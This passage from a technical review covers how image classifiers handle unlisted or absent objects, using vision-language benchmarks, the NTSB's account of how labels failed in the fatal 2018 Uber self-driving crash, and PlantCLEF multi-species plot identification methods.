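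*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the correct option from questions about videos and found that models were nearly as confident in a wrong option as they had been in the right one. This may be why they avoid "None of the above", which usually got a probability near zero. Moving it to a different position in the list didn't solve the problem. A confidence threshold would also do little to catch these wrong answers.

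Larger and more recent models still make a related mistake. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) edited an essential part out of the object in each of 452 images, then asked nine models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the original images, but chose "not visible" for an average of only 51% of the edited ones. Scores on the edited images ranged from 40% for MiMo v2.6 Pro to 70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 47%. Missing parts are a different problem from unlisted objects, but both require the model to report that something suggested by the question is absent.

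Models decline to answer more readily when they get no options. *VisionTrap* (2025), which tests models on unanswerable questions about images, reports that GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions about one group of images when it had options and on 89% without them. For questions about objects and animals, the figures were 74% and 93%. Adding an "Unknown" option is less dependable. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added one to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. As the images became more degraded, some models chose "Unknown" much more often, while others hardly ever chose it.

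In the agricultural study, however, accuracy fell by 12 to 28 points when Ranario and colleagues replaced the options with an open question, partly because the models had to name a disease instead of recognising its name. One compromise would be to ask an open question, then compare the answer with the list and keep the original answer if nothing on the list is close. This would keep "octopus", which the mapping used by Kisel and colleagues would replace.

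### What "unlisted" means for a model trained on the web

All of these tests supply a list, which determines which objects are unlisted. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) consider the harder case of a model that can answer questions about anything. They argue that nobody can write down all the categories such a model has learned, because its training data came from the open web and its developers often don't publish them. Collecting very rare objects doesn't solve this, because nobody can confirm that they are new to the model, and they may have little to do with real use.

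Lin and colleagues therefore drop the idea of an unseen category. They reason that training on captions teaches a model mostly about the main objects in ordinary views, so they call an object OOD if it is marginal to the scene or appears in an unusual form. To find these objects, they ran CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, on everyday and driving photographs. They flagged an object if its label scored below 0.05 or lower than another label. They put objects flagged by one model in an easier group and those flagged by both in a harder one.

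Ten models were asked whether each image contained a given object and, separately, whether it did not, so that a bias toward answering "yes" wouldn't improve their scores.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary cases | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |

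Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the drop is large. Some of the drop comes from how the objects were selected. Lin and colleagues chose objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 had trouble with, and several of the tested models process images with CLIP or a similar model. Using other models to select the objects changed accuracy by only about two points, but those models had also learned by matching images to text.

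By the definitions used here, most objects in OODBench would be listed ones. For example, the question names a car and the photograph contains one, though it may be small, half hidden or out of place. OODBench therefore measures how often a model overlooks a listed object in a busy scene, which is the problem GL-MCM is meant to solve. It provides little evidence about whether a model would reject an unlisted object, such as an octopus. Counting was harder than recognising objects. On the images with objects that both models had flagged, GPT-4o recognised that the named object was present in 76% of cases, but both recognised it and counted it correctly in only 36%.

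Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest group from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.0% to 78.1%.

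## Field evidence: a fatal crash, skin lesions and vegetation plots

Benchmarks stop at the classifier's label, so they don't measure what happens when a system acts on a wrong one. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the labels the car's software gave her and the path it predicted under each one.

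### How the software used its labels

The car was a modified Volvo with eight radars, eleven cameras and one lidar unit, which measures distances with laser light. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software combined data from all three kinds of sensor and labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. This is the "one label or none" design from the theory section, with three listed labels.

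According to the NTSB's timeline, though, the software's first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, so it was not classifying photographs. In the camera recordings, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The crash is therefore better evidence of what a wrong label can lead to than of why image classifiers produce one.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains how a label became a predicted path:

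1. The label gave the object a goal. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane.
2. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where it had already detected the object.
3. If the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions.
4. An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software assumed that it would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
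5. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no set goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian.

Herzberg was walking from the left side of the road towards the car's lane on the right.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
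| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
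| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

The car did slow slightly during the last few seconds, but only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

### What the single label left out

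A person pushing a bicycle fits two of the three listed categories, but the software could assign only one label at a time and never assigned "pedestrian". The "bicycle" label implied travel along the lane, while a person on foot might be crossing it.

A multi-label design could have returned both labels, though it might have returned only "bicycle". Given both, the software would still have needed a way to combine two conflicting goals. The NTSB doesn't say that the label kept changing because two categories fit, and that can't be the whole explanation, since many of the changes were between "vehicle" and "other".

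The label changes did more damage than any single wrong label would necessarily have done, because with each change the software lost its record of a person moving steadily across the road. But a stable label alone might not have solved the problem. Between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, whenever a label lasted long enough for the software to record a few positions, it still predicted movement along the left lane, apparently because it gave more weight to the goal it assumed for the object than to those positions.

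The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. By a rough calculation, the car would need about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, it was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds beforehand, so the software could have stopped it within these braking limits if it had predicted the crossing by then. The software detected the danger when the car was 1.2 seconds and about 22 metres from impact.

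"Other" was an abstain option, but the car still had to respond to an object it couldn't identify. Its software treated the object as stationary, which is harmless for a traffic cone but dangerous for someone walking towards the lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path to the right of the object. Herzberg was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the path was no longer possible. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining to classify, but here the harm depended on what the unknown object was.

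The car could have predicted Herzberg's path from her earlier positions, whatever label it gave her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions when a label changed. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber told the NTSB that this version labelled her a pedestrian at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

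This result is encouraging, but it came from Uber's own simulation. The new version also included other changes and got the label right, so the result doesn't show whether keeping the tracking history would have saved her if the labels had stayed wrong.

### The other causes of the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It did not include the software's labels in the probable cause. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the center console. Her last such glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, almost exactly the period in which the software was changing its labels. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would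 probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The software's designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, which the NTSB gives as the reason the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. A longer label list would not have fixed the problem, because "pedestrian" was already on the list and the system could not use it properly where she was crossing.

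The software's design prevented hard braking even after it recognised the danger. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than its limits allowed, the software delayed its response for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. That was a real concern with an experimental system, but the delay made the operator the main protection, and the operator wasn't looking.

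Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software controlled the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These figures may be optimistic, since the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians.

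The NTSB traced several of these failures to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit. The unit could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and that less than five months before the crash it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed to the crash, as did weak state oversight. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona authorities told investigators they had collected no safety information from self-driving companies.

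Because the crash had so many causes, it is impossible to tell from it how much the label design contributed or how often changing labels are dangerous. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its test fleet had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. But in 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and the NTSB doesn't report how often the software relabelled a person without causing harm. Estimating how often relabelling leads to harm would require a record of every person the cars passed and the labels the software gave them.

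### Unlisted skin lesions

Public challenges can measure error rates because they test many classifiers on the same images. The ISIC 2019 challenge tested skin-lesion classifiers with a "none of the others" category that had no training images. Entrants therefore couldn't train a background class on the supplied images, and Li, Xiao and colleagues' proof suggests that an extra output with no examples is unlikely to learn anything useful. The alternatives were to set a threshold on the existing outputs or to find outlier images elsewhere. The challenge tests whether a classifier can recognise that no listed diagnosis fits, but not how it handles scenes with many objects.

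### Many species in one photograph

PlantCLEF, an annual plant identification challenge, has tested classifiers on photographs containing several species since 2024. Botanists monitor vegetation by marking out small plots, usually 50 by 50 centimetres, and listing every species inside. Entrants try to produce the same list from a photograph taken from above. *Overview of PlantCLEF 2025* (Martellucci, Goëau and colleagues, 2025) describes a label list of 7,806 species from south-western Europe and about 1.4 million training photographs, each with a single label. Most of the training photographs show one plant or part of one, often a flower in close-up. The 2025 test set has 2,105 plot photographs containing around 400 species in total, with an average of about eight per plot.

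Unlike many ImageNet photographs, these training photographs each focus on one plant. The classifier has difficulty when it is given a crowded scene.

The challenge scores each photograph by F1, which penalises both missed species and wrong ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{missed}}$$

Martellucci and colleagues give the example of a mountain plot containing eight species. A classifier returned five names, of which two were correct. It missed six species, so its score is $4/(4+3+6)$, or 0.31. They report 0.333 because they count only five missed species. The three wrong names each had the right genus but the wrong species, such as *Lotus corniculatus* instead of *Lotus alpinus*.

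The organisers average scores first over photographs from the same site and then over sites, so that heavily photographed sites don't dominate the final score. They don't weight errors by their consequences, so missing a common grass lowers the score as much as missing the first sign of an invasive plant, although the second mistake could matter far more to a botanist.

### Cutting the photograph into tiles

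The plot photographs are about 3,000 pixels wide, while the classifier that the organisers supplied takes images 518 pixels wide. If an entrant shrinks the whole photograph to fit, a plant 100 pixels across becomes about 17 pixels across. The classifier also uses a softmax, so all the species in a plot have to share a total probability of 1.

Most teams avoid both problems by cutting the photograph into tiles and classifying each one. *Preprocessing Is All You Need* (Espitalier, 2025) describes the usual steps. The classifier produces softmax probabilities for each tile, and a pooling rule combines them into one score per species for the whole plot. The team then keeps the species that score above a threshold, up to a maximum number. This lets a single-label classifier return several labels without retraining.

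Erten, Gustineli and Cheung (2026), in *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval*, take the maximum over the tiles. Averaging would dilute a plant that appears in only one tile, just as average pooling dilutes a small object. They report an F1 of 0.145 for whole photographs and 0.308 for a four-by-four grid of tiles, on the small part of the test set whose scores entrants could see during the competition.

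Their final method combines four grids, from three by three to six by six, for 86 tiles in total. The larger tiles suit large plants, and the smaller ones suit seedlings. On the larger, hidden part of the test set, this scored 0.401 before they added other improvements, compared with 0.393 for the six-by-six grid alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from tiling itself rather than from combining grid sizes. With 190 tiles, from grids of four by four to eight by eight, the score fell to 0.373, possibly because taking the maximum across more tiles increases the chance of a false match.

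Cutting out each plant instead of using a regular grid hasn't worked well so far. Martellucci and colleagues note that object detectors struggle with dense vegetation, where plants overlap and have no clear boundaries. Erten and colleagues added crops from a newer segmentation model, SAM 3, to their tiles and saw no consistent improvement. They suspect that the irregular crops looked too different from the tiles they had set up the rest of the method for.

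### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table gives scores on the hidden part of each test set, which decides the ranking.

| Year | Entry | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Winner | 0.287 |
| 2025 | Organisers' tiling baseline | 0.217 |
| 2025 | Winner, Espitalier | 0.365 |
| 2026 | Seventh place | 0.403 |
| 2026 | Third place, Erten and colleagues | 0.439 |

The rise from 2024 to 2025 is hard to interpret because the organisers introduced a more varied test set. The rise from 2025 to 2026 is easier to interpret because they reused the same data, according to ImageCLEF's *PlantCLEF2026*. However, teams had an extra year to adapt their methods to those photographs, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new plots.

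Even the best-scoring classifier misses many species. Martellucci and colleagues write that the 2025 winner's score typically reflects four or five correct species per photograph, with relatively few wrong ones. This doesn't fit their own figures. In a plot with eight species, four correct answers and one wrong one would give an F1 of 0.62. A classifier that returned eight names would score about 0.37 if three were correct. To get the winner's score of 0.439, it would need three or four correct.

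A classifier's accuracy on single plants is also a poor guide to its score on plots. The organisers' classifier puts the right species first in 75.9% of single-plant photographs. Raj, de Mel and colleagues (2026), whose entry came seventh, report in *PlantCLEF 2026* a correlation of only about 0.4 between a model's single-plant accuracy and its plot score. When they varied how much of their network they retrained, the version with the best single-plant accuracy had the worst plot score.

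One-label training doesn't entirely explain low scores on plots, because some of the difficulty comes from how the photographs are compressed rather than from the number of species. Espitalier noticed that nearly all the training photographs store colour at reduced resolution in the same way, while about a third of the plot photographs do it differently. He found that recompressing the plot photographs after shrinking them could noticeably change the results. Martellucci and colleagues say this step, with settings matched to the training photographs, was an important part of his win.

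### Stones, shoes and species that don't belong

Besides plants, plot photographs show soil, stones, measuring tapes and sometimes the photographer's shoes. None of these is on the label list, and the supplied classifier had no background class. *Overview of PlantCLEF 2024* (Goëau, Espitalier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team found high confidence scores on many areas without plants. Tiling makes this worse in one way, because a tile can contain only sand, and the softmax still divides its full probability among 7,806 species.

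The 2024 winners used a segmentation model and rules about colour and shape to exclude areas without plants. They also combined predictions from repeated photographs of the same plot. Together, these changes raised their score from about 0.185 to 0.287. Goëau and colleagues conclude that rejecting such areas is critical, and suggest adding categories such as rock and sand to the training data.

Later results make that conclusion less certain. In 2025, several teams tried to filter out areas without plants, and Martellucci and colleagues found no consistent benefit. The 2024 gain may have come largely from the repeated photographs, or that year's test set may have contained more bare ground. Nobody has tested the two changes separately on the same images. F1 also doesn't distinguish between giving a species name to a stone and giving it to a similar plant.

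Ruling out implausible species helped more clearly. Erten and colleagues lowered a species' score if the training data contained few sightings within 250 kilometres of the area where they estimated the plot to be, or if the species usually grew at a different altitude. The distance part of the adjustment multiplies the score by

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \min\left(1, \frac{n}{40}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of nearby sightings. A species with 40 or more keeps its full score, one with ten keeps about a third, and one with none keeps a tenth. They also removed about 3,000 species whose sightings centred on places outside France, Spain, Italy and Switzerland.

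They measured the effect by removing parts of the method one after another. These scores come from a version that reached 0.458. They didn't choose it as a final entry because it had scored lower on the visible part of the test set.

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.458 |
| Without comparison to similar training photographs | 0.445 |
| Also without location and altitude adjustments | 0.404 |
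| Also without combining repeated visits | 0.401 |
| Also with only one grid, five by five | 0.385 |

The location and altitude adjustments made the largest difference, about four points. In effect, they shorten the label list for each site, which leaves fewer chances for a wrong match. But they also make it harder to report a newly arrived plant, and botanists monitor plots partly to detect invasive species. When the classifier is confident in a match that is unlikely for the site, a monitoring project might do better to send it to a botanist than to suppress it.

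### Training on artificial plots

If one-label training is part of the problem, training on scenes with several labels should help. Botanists have labelled too few real plots for this, so two teams made artificial ones. In 2024, one team combined photographs of different species into one picture and trained a classifier to name them all. Goëau and colleagues reported a score of 0.191 for this classifier, slightly below the team's 0.198 with the supplied classifier and tiles.

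Erten and colleagues built their artificial plots from features instead of pixels. Each plot combined 16 sets of features, five from labelled photographs of single plants and 11 from other images. When those 11 also came from training photographs, the new model scored 0.122, far below the 0.308 from simply combining tiles.

The score fell to 0.091 when the 11 came from real plots, although this should have made the training more realistic. Those tiles had no labels, so Erten and colleagues gave a tile a species name only if it closely matched a training photograph, as about 5% did. The model was therefore trained on many real tiles full of plants but with no species recorded, and it learned to give low scores to anything that looked like a real plot, even when it contained listed species the model was supposed to find.
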